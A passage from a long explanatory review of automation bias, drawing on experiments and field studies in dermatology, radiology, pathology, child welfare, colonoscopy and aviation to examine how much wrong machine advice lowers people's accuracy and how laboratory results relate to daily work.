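Readers' eye movements changed much less than their decisions. On cancers the AI system missed, their eyes settled on a spot 0.44 times per second with the system and 0.47 times without it, while the share of these cancers they identified fell by almost half. As in the 2004 experiment, readers may sometimes have seen a suspicious area and dismissed it because it was unmarked. But the rate covers the whole reading, so it cannot show whether they did this or looked just as actively in the wrong places.

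### Explanations in plain language

The evidence so far suggests that physicians do worse when AI advice is wrong. But Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. The study later appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In one of its experiments, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI, an image classifier the researchers had trained, was right on ten of each person's photographs and wrong on two.

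Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the answer, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an older language model that can process images. The gains and losses in the table are percentage-point changes from participants' accuracy without AI. The break-even values are calculated from these changes.

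| Information with the AI's answer | Gain when right (*G*) | Loss when wrong (*L*) | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 8.6 | 14.6 | 63% |
| Heat map | 9.5 | 15.3 | 62% |
| Similar photographs | 10.9 | 17.0 | 61% |
| Written explanation | 13.4 | 21.1 | 61% |

Written explanations increased both the loss from wrong advice and the gain from correct advice in nearly the same proportion, so the break-even reliability hardly changed. Because the AI was right 83% of the time, people with written explanations improved most overall, by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for those who saw only its answer and confidence. The explanations made people follow the AI more but didn't help them tell when it was wrong.

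In one example, the classifier mistook a harmless but unusual mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation described the mole's uneven shape, colour and border as signs of cancer. The explanation was plausible because the mole did look irregular, and someone without medical training had no way of knowing that harmless moles can look like that too.

In the researchers' statistical model, when the AI was wrong, written explanations lowered accuracy by 4.8 points more than the plain answer did. The 95% confidence interval was 0.3 to 9.3, so the extra loss may be small. The researchers' instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so explanations that expressed doubt could have had a different effect.

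### Why the physicians appeared to lose nothing

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians each viewed 12 photographs and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each one. The photographs used in the experiment covered more than 30 skin conditions. AI advice raised the accuracy of the physicians' first diagnosis by about 21 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by at most about two points, whatever explanation they saw.

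The result is weak evidence that physicians resist wrong advice, although Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. If they were about as accurate on the photographs that the AI got wrong, following every wrong suggestion could have lowered their accuracy by at most about 11.5 percentage points. Physicians who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another would have followed the AI's advice without becoming less accurate.

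The comparison with lay people is also confounded, because the two groups differed in more than medical knowledge. The lay people chose between two answers and were right about 70% of the time without help, so their accuracy could fall much further. The groups also saw different photographs and used different AI models.

Xu and colleagues tried to separate expertise from the task by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among the students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13). But this definition also fits people who know too little to diagnose any case by themselves, so the students may have followed wrong advice more readily or may simply have known less. The students also never did the lay people's task,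 so the experiment cannot show where they fall between lay people and physicians.

The order of advice also mattered, though the evidence for physicians is weak. Some participants decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others saw it from the start and then reconsidered with it hidden. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. However, each of the eight combinations of order and explanation had only about 19 physicians, so the difference is about four people. Final accuracy was no lower when the AI came first. Columbia DBMI nevertheless treats the order as a vulnerability for physicians, and Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

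### Right judgements overturned

Comparing each judgement before and after advice can reveal changes that averages hide. *Stuck on Suggestions* made this comparison with 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a cell-detection program that the researchers had trained. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

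Of the 560 estimates made with the program's help, 38 changed from right to wrong when the program was wrong, and 29 changed from wrong to right when it was right. The researchers counted the 38 as automation bias, a rate of about 7%.

The 7% rate is hard to compare with others because its denominator includes estimates on which the program was right and estimates that were wrong from the beginning. Wrong advice could not have overturned a right judgement in either case, so the rate among judgements that it could have overturned must be higher. In an experiment in Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. Part of the difference between the two rates may come from how the researchers counted.

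Chance may also explain some of the 38 reversals. Experts who estimate the same image twice sometimes give different answers. Because an estimate can only fall on one side of the threshold or the other, an expert who changes from right to wrong will always end up agreeing with a program that is wrong. A group that made both estimates without AI would show how often experts make this change by chance.

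The program improved the estimates overall. Without time pressure, it reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. A ten-second limit made experts rely on the program more. It did not increase the number of right judgements they overturned, but those judgements ended up further from the truth, by 27.8 points on average compared with 19.4 without the limit.

A machine can also confirm a judgement that was already wrong. Accuracy then stays the same, but the expert may become more certain and less likely to seek a second opinion. A count of overturned judgements leaves out this harm. The pathology experts' average confidence rose with the program, from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) examined why radiology residents revised their assessments after seeing AI output. When they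 changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

People may not notice when advice has made their decisions less accurate. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 second-year medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after using an AI chatbot. Sixty-five students improved and 26 got worse. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they could apparently tell that it had changed their minds but not whether it had made them more accurate. The weakest students gained most on average.

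### Expertise and the kind of error

Expertise seems to protect doctors against some kinds of wrong advice but not others. The screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience lost 32 points on the cancers that the AI missed, but its false marks did not mislead them.

An experiment on aneurysms, dangerous bulges in blood vessels, supports the same conclusion. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. The table shows how often they rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there.

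| Experience | Without AI | With AI | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% | 40 |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% | 13 |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0 |

The three groups read the same scans and were about equally accurate without AI. Unlike in the skin experiments, differences in the task or in unaided accuracy therefore cannot easily explain why the groups had different losses in accuracy. But each group had only three readers, so one unusually cautious or trusting reader could change the pattern.

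An expert can examine a false mark and reject it after recognizing, for example, a harmless blood vessel. That knowledge doesn't help if the AI marks nothing and the expert stops searching too soon. This could explain why experienced readers resisted false marks in both experiments but still missed cancers that the AI had not marked. No experiment has yet compared beginners and experts on both kinds of error using the same cases.

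The effect of expertise depends on how difficult the case is. Even a beginner can recognise wrong advice on an easy case. On a very hard case, an expert may be wrong without any advice, so wrong advice can do little to lower their accuracy. The loss should be largest on cases that people can usually get right by themselves but are unsure about. These cases will be different for beginners and experts, so an experiment with only one level of difficulty may make either group look more vulnerable.

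Studies also count errors in different ways. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a study of residents in breast imaging, classifies any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, although a resident might have chosen the same wrong answer without the AI. This measure would make less skilled people look more biased even if they ignored the AI.

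### How often the machines were wrong

In most of these experiments, the AI often gave wrong advice, because researchers cannot ask busy doctors to read hundreds of cases to observe a few mistakes. The table compares the experiments.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | Origin of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 cases | Human experts wrote them |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 50, all in the last 40 | Planted in a simulated system |
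| Qazi and colleagues, 2025 | 3 of 6 in one group | Planted in ChatGPT-4o's recommendations |
| Qazi and colleagues, 2026 | 3 of 6 in both groups | Planted in ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 | A commercial system's own errors, deliberately over-represented |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | 2 of 12 | The classifier's own errors |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | about 2.5 of 12 | The classifier's own errors |
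| *Stuck on Suggestions* | substantial errors on about half of 20 images | The program's own errors |

The first two experiments had no real system whose error rate could serve as a comparison. For ChatGPT, the 92% that GPT-4 scored by itself in the earlier trial is a rough guide. That score measures the quality of its reasoning, not the share of cases it got right, but it suggests that a language model would fail on far fewer than half of such cases. The 14-point difference in Qazi and colleagues' first trial is therefore not an estimate of how much errors would lower physicians' scores in ordinary use. If physicians had received one wrong recommendation in 20 cases and scored 23 points lower on that case, their average would have fallen by only about one point.

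The physicians in the skin experiment had the reverse problem, because they received much better advice than the same classifier would have given them on an ordinary selection of photographs of the four main diseases. The researchers chose photographs for them on which the classifier was right about 79% of the time, but in testing its accuracy averaged across those diseases was only 48%. For the lay people, they chose photographs on which it was right 83% of the time, close to its 85% in testing.

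## From the laboratory to daily work

A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system needs to know how its own doctors will respond to the system's mistakes in daily work. The experiments measured that response in people who knew they were being studied and who had usually spent only a few hours with the machine. Working conditions could make the loss when wrong (*L*) larger or smaller.

### How a job differs from an experiment

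Machines usually make far fewer mistakes at work than in an experiment. Noticing a planted error reminds participants to check the machine's advice. In the last AutoCAMS experiment, students who had already received one wrong diagnosis were much less likely to follow a later one. Workers get fewer such reminders, so each mistake should do more harm.

Participants also have reason to suspect a trick, because they know they are being tested and researchers often tell them that the machine can fail. At work that suspicion fades, which should increase the loss of accuracy. The increase may be small, because Skitka's students followed most of the wrong directives even after a warning. Some participants may even be less suspicious in a laboratory than at work, if they assume that the experimenters want them to use the aid.

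A mistake in an experiment has little consequence for the participant, whereas a mistake at work can kill somebody. Higher stakes should make people check the machine's advice more, which reduces the accuracy they lose when it is wrong. When people cannot check, the effect depends on the kind of error. A radiologist who fears missing a cancer more than recalling a healthy woman has reason to act on a doubtful mark and to distrust a film without marks, which makes commission errors more likely and omission errors less likely.

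Most experiments last minutes or hours, but people may use a machine at work for years. The effect of long use on the loss of accuracy probably depends on whether they find out about the machine's mistakes. A driver who follows a navigation system into a dead end notices the mistake at once, and with daily use learns which roads the system gets wrong. A cancer that a program left unmarked may be found a year later at another hospital. The reader who missed it then doesn't hear of the mistake, and the program seems reliable. Some evidence suggests that long use can do harm. Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots in the 1998 simulator experiment were more prone to omission errors, although those pilots may have differed from the others in more than their time with automation.

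Workers also have colleagues and procedures, which most experiments leave out. A second reader or a required confirmation can catch a mistake and reduce the loss of accuracy. The critics in the dispute over nuclear control rooms had this kind of protection in mind. But some procedures make it harder to correct the machine. If a worker needs permission to reject its advice but not to accept it, accepting is easier, and the loss could grow.

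Adding up the effects requires knowing the size of each one as well as its direction. The alternative is to look at what people did when a machine in daily use was wrong.

### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving its child-welfare hotline staff a computer-generated risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. Two statistical models used public records to predict whether the county would later remove a child from the home and whether someone would report the child again. The staff then decided whether to send an investigator. If the score for removal was 18 or higher, the software flagged the call for investigation, and a worker who wanted to close it needed a supervisor's approval.

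A software fault then created a test that would have been unethical to run deliberately. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the models calculated some scores as if events in a family's records had never happened. Most scores were still correct or close, but some were far off.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged calls, but only 57% of those that the correct score would not have flagged. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest.

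The workers had a good deal of information besides the score. They heard what the caller said, and they could open the county's records, which still contained the history that the faulty queries had missed. They had also learned to judge calls before the tool existed. The tool displayed only a score, without reasons, which may have helped. A list of the facts behind the score might have exposed the fault, but it might also have led workers to think they did not need to open the records.

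The workers may not have noticed the errors. A worker who ignored the score and relied on the call and the records would also have investigated more of the calls whose correct score was high, because the models drew on the same records. The tool did influence the workers to some extent. After its introduction, they investigated more of the highest-risk calls and fewer of the low-risk ones, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. The nine-point difference is therefore good evidence that they used information other than the score, but weaker evidence that they recognised errors.

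The nine-point difference also doesn't give *L*, because calculating *L* requires knowing how often workers would have investigated the wrongly flagged calls without a score. Before they had the tool, workers investigated about 45% of all calls and 58% of those that the correct score would have flagged. If their rate for the wrongly flagged calls would have been between these two, the wrong flags raised it by at most about 12 points. That is less than most of the losses in the laboratory, but the estimate is rough and assumes that the calls before and after the tool's introduction were similar.

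Among calls that the tool should have flagged, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low. Yet the share of such calls investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterward, and De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this rise to the tool. If a missing flag made no difference, the flags alone cannot explain the rise. The tool may have led workers to study the records more closely. Or the calls with badly wrong scores may have involved more alarming allegations, which would have hidden the effect of the missing flag.

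Workers were also in a good position to correct this fault, because they could look up the facts that the models lacked. The encouraging result may not hold when a model has all the facts but weighs them badly, because the worker then has no missing fact to find.

People may also correct errors in one direction more than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that were wrong because of human mistakes. The judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, and to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. A single value of *L* for all wrong recommendations would hide that difference.

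### Mammography programs in American clinics

In the 2004 experiment, British film readers who had the R2 ImageChecker program recalled fewer women with cancer and fewer healthy women than readers without it. At seven American facilities that introduced the same program between 1998 and 2002, radiologists instead recalled more healthy women (specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%), and biopsies became about 20% more frequent. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but there were too few cancers to rule out chance.

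The British experimenters had filled their set with cancers that the program failed to mark, while radiologists in a clinic mostly see healthy women with false marks. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that, even on the most optimistic estimate of its benefit, such a program would help a radiologist find one extra cancer in 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

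These programs had looked more useful in reading tests. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a test from 2003, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers found only after a screening mammogram had been judged normal. With a program's marks, the radiologists identified 42% of the cancers instead of 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the women without cancer instead of 17%. Recalls also rose in the seven clinics, but there was no clear gain in cancers found.

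Lehman and colleagues examined a much larger record, of 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 American radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Cancer registries showed which women were diagnosed within a year. The table gives the results for all the radiologists, and for 107 who read some mammograms with a program and some without.

| Radiologists | Sensitivity with the program | Sensitivity without it | Specificity with the program | Specificity without it |
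|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.3% | 87.3% | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| The 107 who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% | 89.6% |

Across all radiologists, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Inexperience with the programs does not explain the lack of benefit, because leaving out each radiologist's first year of use did not change the results. The programs may have changed which cancers radiologists found. With a program, they found more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue, but did not find more cases of invasive cancer.

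The second row is more worrying because it compares the same radiologists with and without a program, so the gap in sensitivity can't be due to better radiologists tending to work without one. But the radiologists read different women's mammograms in the two conditions, often at different clinics. They read only 45,990 mammograms without a program. At the study's average of about five cancers per 1,000 mammograms, those would include about 230 cancers, so the six-point gap corresponds to about 15 cancers. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result.

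These figures combine cancers that a program marked with cancers that it missed, so they do not give *L* directly, but the formula for the net effect can show how large *L* would have to be. If the programs marked 90% of cancers, as ImageChecker had done in an earlier evaluation, and correct marks brought no gain, a net loss of 2 points would require a loss of 20 points on the unmarked cancers. That is not far from the losses of 25 and 32 points in the two reading experiments on missed cancers.

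If the programs missed 10% of cancers, a net loss of 6.3 points in sensitivity would require a loss of 63 points on the cancers they left unmarked, and more if correct marks helped at all. That seems too large. Either the programs missed many more than 10% of cancers in practice, or something else lowered sensitivity in that group.

Random assignment could remove some of these doubts, but only if the groups being compared differ only in whether they use the program. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a trial with 31,057 women, compared one reader using a program with two readers working without it. This helps a clinic decide whether software can replace the second reader, but it does not isolate the program's effect on one reader's decisions, because the number of readers also changed.

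### When unaided accuracy changes

Half of the 107 radiologists used a program for at least 93% of their mammograms. Using a program that often may change how a radiologist reads the rest, so their unaided accuracy may differ from what it would have been if they had never used one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a change at four Polish clinics. At the end of 2021, the clinics began using ENDO-AID, an AI system that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. They used it on some dates and not on others, so the endoscopists still did many examinations without it. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

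In the three months before the AI system arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 examinations performed without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

With the system on, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations. That was 2.9 percentage points higher than in unaided examinations in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in examinations before the system arrived. The system therefore looks helpful or harmful depending on the baseline, though chance could explain either difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because their unaided examinations had already become worse.

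They think the endoscopists may have come to depend on the system and become less focused without it. But the clinics also became busier, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the later period, not counting the first 100 at each clinic. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned that the extra workload could have lowered detection (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible cause. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could happen if their early results had been unusually good by chance.

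Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced endoscopists were unlikely to change much in three months for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same argument, AI is unlikely to have eroded their skill so quickly. A lapse in attention could develop faster, and it would also fit the finding that they detected as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, since these are usually larger and easier to see.

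A Norwegian trial did not find the same fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 endoscopists between 2021 and 2025. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with an AI system called GI Genius, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

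| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the trial does not rule out a decline among the experienced endoscopists, because the confidence interval extends to a fall in their detection rate of about five percentage points, almost as large as the fall in Poland.

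The difference between the two studies might also come from the endoscopists' access to the AI. Those in Poland worked with it on some days and without it on others, whereas those in Norway no longer had it by the last phase. People who will soon have the system again may be slower to return to their old way of searching.

A decline in unaided accuracy also distorts *L*. Suppose doctors decide 80% of cases correctly without a machine and 50% when it gives wrong advice, so that *L* is 30 points. If years with the machine reduce their unaided accuracy to 70%, *L* falls to 20 points, even though they still decide only 50% of cases correctly when the machine is wrong. Researchers who start measuring only after a machine has been in use for years could therefore mistake a decline in doctors' own ability for resistance to bad advice.

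### Two aircraft accidents

Accident reports can show in detail how people lose attention when lives depend on it. On 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were approaching Miami when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down did not come on. They set the autopilot to hold the aircraft at 2,000 feet while they looked for the cause. Someone probably pushed a control column by accident, which switched off the altitude hold, and the aircraft began to descend. A chime sounded after it had lost 250 feet, but nobody reacted. The aircraft crashed in the Everglades, and 101 people died.

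In February 1985, one of the four engines on China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, lost power at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The autopilot kept correcting for the uneven thrust while the aircraft slowed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. Everyone survived. American investigators named the captain's over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause.

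Neither autopilot was a decision aid, but both accidents resemble laboratory results. The TriStar's crew stopped watching the altitude while dealing with another problem, much as participants in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment missed faults while busy steering. The Boeing's autopilot hid a growing problem until the autopilot had almost no control left, as in the simulated icing flights. Both crews had training, colleagues and procedures, and their own lives were at stake, so such errors are possible even under these conditions.

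We cannot tell from the accidents how often the errors happen, because crews who notice a slow descent in time never appear in an accident report. Two accidents in 12 years could happen if crews hardly ever neglect their instruments, or if they often do but nearly always avoid an accident. Investigators also know how the flight ended, which makes the warning signs look more obvious to them than they were to a crew with a full panel of instruments and a broken light.

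### Cases with no known outcome

To calculate *L* from daily work, researchers need to know what the machine advised, what the person decided, what the right decision was, and what people would have decided without the machine. Field studies rarely have all four. Lehman and colleagues knew from cancer registries which women had cancer, whether or not a radiologist had recalled them, but the published comparison does not separate marked from unmarked cancers. De-Arteaga and colleagues knew which score each worker had seen, but they judged it against a corrected score, which is also only a prediction.

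Investigators visited only the families whose calls workers had passed on, so there are no findings for the calls that workers closed. Among the investigated calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. The workers had evidently chosen many of these calls well.

If closed calls are not investigated, the records can't show what share of a tool's errors workers corrected. Suppose a tool advises workers to close 100 calls. They close 80 and send the other 20 for investigation, and investigators find a child in danger in 12 of those. The tool was therefore wrong at least 12 times. The records would look the same whether 0, 12 or 48 of the closed calls concerned a child in danger, but the workers would have corrected all of the tool's errors in the first case, half in the second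 and a fifth in the third.

The rate at which people follow a machine is easier to record, but it is a poor measure of *L*. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges in one experiment followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time. If the tool was right 70% of the time, those judges could have followed all of its right recommendations and none of its wrong ones, or 70% of each. And judges who detain a defendant before trial never learn whether that person would have returned to court.

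*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who worked with an algorithm, had detailed notes on what the advisers did. It recommends that future studies also record the algorithm's outputs and how advisers used them. These records would show which advice people rejected, but not whether the adviser or the algorithm was right in cases that nobody followed up.

A county could fill that gap by investigating a random sample of the calls its workers had closed, such as one in 50, and using the results to estimate how many dangerous cases they had missed. To measure how accurate workers are without the score, it would also have to withhold the score on some randomly chosen calls and investigate a sample of those too.

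Even then, the result might not last. *Discretion in the Loop* points out that people may rely on a tool differently outside a trial, for example if it starts to give more false alarms. The county would have to repeat the measurement whenever the tool or its error rate changed. If the tool's errors were rare, the county would also need a very large number of calls to find enough of them.

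## When the machine is almost never wrong

Staff who work with a good machine see few errors, so a hospital could wait years to find out how its doctors respond to them. Researchers avoid the wait by planting errors, usually in 5% to 50% of cases. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (2019), Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues had 96 people monitor automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. Some physicians in the ChatGPT trials received wrong recommendations on half of their cases. A machine in everyday use may fail once in several thousand cases. If it failed once in 5,000, an experimenter who showed 50 people 100 cases each could expect one failure in total.

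Airlines and screening programmes usually find out eventually whether the machine was right, but their records contain very few failures.

### One failure per session

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman made the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. One group of participants simultaneously steered a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and monitored its engines. A second group only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task.

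About half of the people doing three tasks detected the failure, and fewer did so in the last ten minutes of the session than in the first ten. People did better when they monitored the engines under manual control. But people who have just seen several malfunctions expect more of them, so that difference would be a loss when wrong (*L*) only if malfunctions were equally rare in both conditions.

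Reliance on the automation may not explain all of the late decline. Detection also fell over the session in the simple vigilance task, so half an hour of waiting may be enough to reduce attention. But the people who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late.

In a more recent experiment, *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, one missed target and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the miss (95% confidence interval about 24% to 46%), while 67% caught the false alarm. There was no unaided group, so these detection rates don't measure how much the automation's errors lowered accuracy.

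Participants who noticed the errors trusted the automation less afterwards, while those who missed them trusted it more. Two colleagues using the same machine can therefore judge its reliability very differently.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey extrapolated from laboratory experiments and expected people to detect even fewer failures at the rates found in real systems. But the laboratory results don't show a clear decline in detection as failures become rarer. When the automated routine in the experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh missed about 12% of malfunctions, people used to constant automation caught about a third of those it missed. In another experiment, where the automation failed once in a session, about half of the people caught the failure, although the two experiments also differed in other ways. The AutoCAMS students also did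 no worse after 20 correct diagnoses than after five.

Parasuraman and Manzey may still be right, because one failure in half an hour is very different from one in a year. The best evidence for their prediction comes from research on how people search for rare things.

### Rare targets in visual search

People miss rare things even without advice from a machine. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. They also decided much sooner that an image contained no tool when tools were rare.

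Giving up early is one likely cause. Another is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something unexpected. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically reduces both false alarms and correct detections, as a stricter standard of evidence would.

Some of the misses may be mistaken key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 people, half of whom could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without that key, people missed 10% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. With the key, they missed 4% and 10%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Many people had evidently seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit.

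Such slips are less likely in a hospital. Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered in under three seconds on average, whereas a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. They also cite a 2003 radiology experiment in which rarity had no significant effect on accuracy, and they doubt that rarity causes many misses outside the laboratory.

A later study in a working clinic suggests that it does. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, according to AuntMinnie's *Is the human brain wired to miss breast cancer*, and 12% in the later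 session, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* (2013).

Seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed were found by all six radiologists, and each of the other eight by at least one, so the cancers were visible. Evans thinks radiologists in the clinic notice something suspicious and decide it is probably harmless. However, the later session differed from the clinic in more than the number of cancers. No patient was waiting for the result, and a needless recall would have had no consequences.

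People miss even rarer targets more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), Mitroff and Biggs studied players of a game who searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The detection rate followed the logarithm of frequency, so it fell by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold fall in frequency. This pattern cannot continue indefinitely, because the detection rate cannot fall below zero, so it does not predict the rate for items that appear one time in 100,000.

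When a decision aid catches most problems, the ones left for a person to find are rarer. Suppose 50 of 10,000 women have cancer, and a program marks 45 of the cancers. Without the program, a reader is looking for cancer in one of every 200 women. A reader who relies on the marks and searches the unmarked films is looking for the other five cancers, or about one in 2,000 women if most films carry no marks. This reader could miss more of those five than a reader without the program would, because they are so rare, even without placing any special trust in machines.

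But rarity also makes unaided people less accurate, which can make *L* smaller. Suppose readers with a program find 50% of the cancers it leaves unmarked, both in a test and in a clinic. If unaided readers find 88% of the same cancers in the test and 70% in the clinic, as the radiologists did in the study by Evans and colleagues, *L* is 38 points in the test and 20 in the clinic. A machine's failures can therefore lower people's accuracy less at work than in a laboratory, even if people detect fewer of those failures at work.

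### Unexpected events in flight simulators

Research on pilots allows a similar comparison between surprises and events that people have some reason to expect. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, pooled 25 experiments in realistic flight simulators. Each included an unexpected event, such as another aircraft moving onto the runway, a radio tower in the flight path or a warning light coming on. On average, pilots missed 32% of these events.

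The table shows how often they missed the first such event in an experiment and how often they missed later ones.

| Where the event appeared | First event missed | Later events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| In the cockpit | 41% | 41% |

Pilots missed events outside the cockpit about twice as often when they had no reason to expect one. They missed events inside the cockpit equally often whether or not they had reason to expect one. This surprised Wickens and colleagues, who suspected that other differences between the experiments had hidden an effect of expectation.

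Such differences may also have exaggerated the effect for outside events. Many of the experiments on first events used a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the planned route as a path for the pilot to follow and keeps pilots' eyes inside the cockpit. Pilots missed 55% of first outside events with this display and 33% without it. The gap between that 33% and the 23% missed for later events is about 10 points instead of 27, though pilots may also have had the display for a few of the later events.

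A computer model in the same paper gives a similar figure. It simulates where a pilot looks, based on how noticeable and important each thing is, how much effort it takes to look there and how likely a change is. The model counts an event as missed if the simulated eye does not reach it within 7.5 seconds. Lowering only the expectation of an event, from slight to zero, raised the predicted miss rate by about 10 points. Wickens and colleagues suggested that the much larger gap in the data came from either the highway display or something special about a first failure that the model left out. The gap in the data shrinks to 10 points without the display, which favours the first explanation.

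Most of these events were hazards rather than machine errors, and the pooled figures include no comparison with unaided pilots. They show that professionals in realistic simulators often overlook things they do not expect. Wickens and colleagues had hoped to add real accidents, but in nearly all the relevant reports the pilots eventually noticed the problem, and without video or eye tracking, the flight data rarely showed when they noticed it.

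### The first failure

If a machine's first error lowers the accuracy of a person's decisions more than later errors do, experiments with many planted errors understate the loss of accuracy from each error at work. When a machine fails only once in several years, almost every error a worker encounters is their first.

Some of the clearest evidence for such an effect comes from the AutoCAMS students. They were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis or overlook an unreported fault if they had already encountered the same kind of error.

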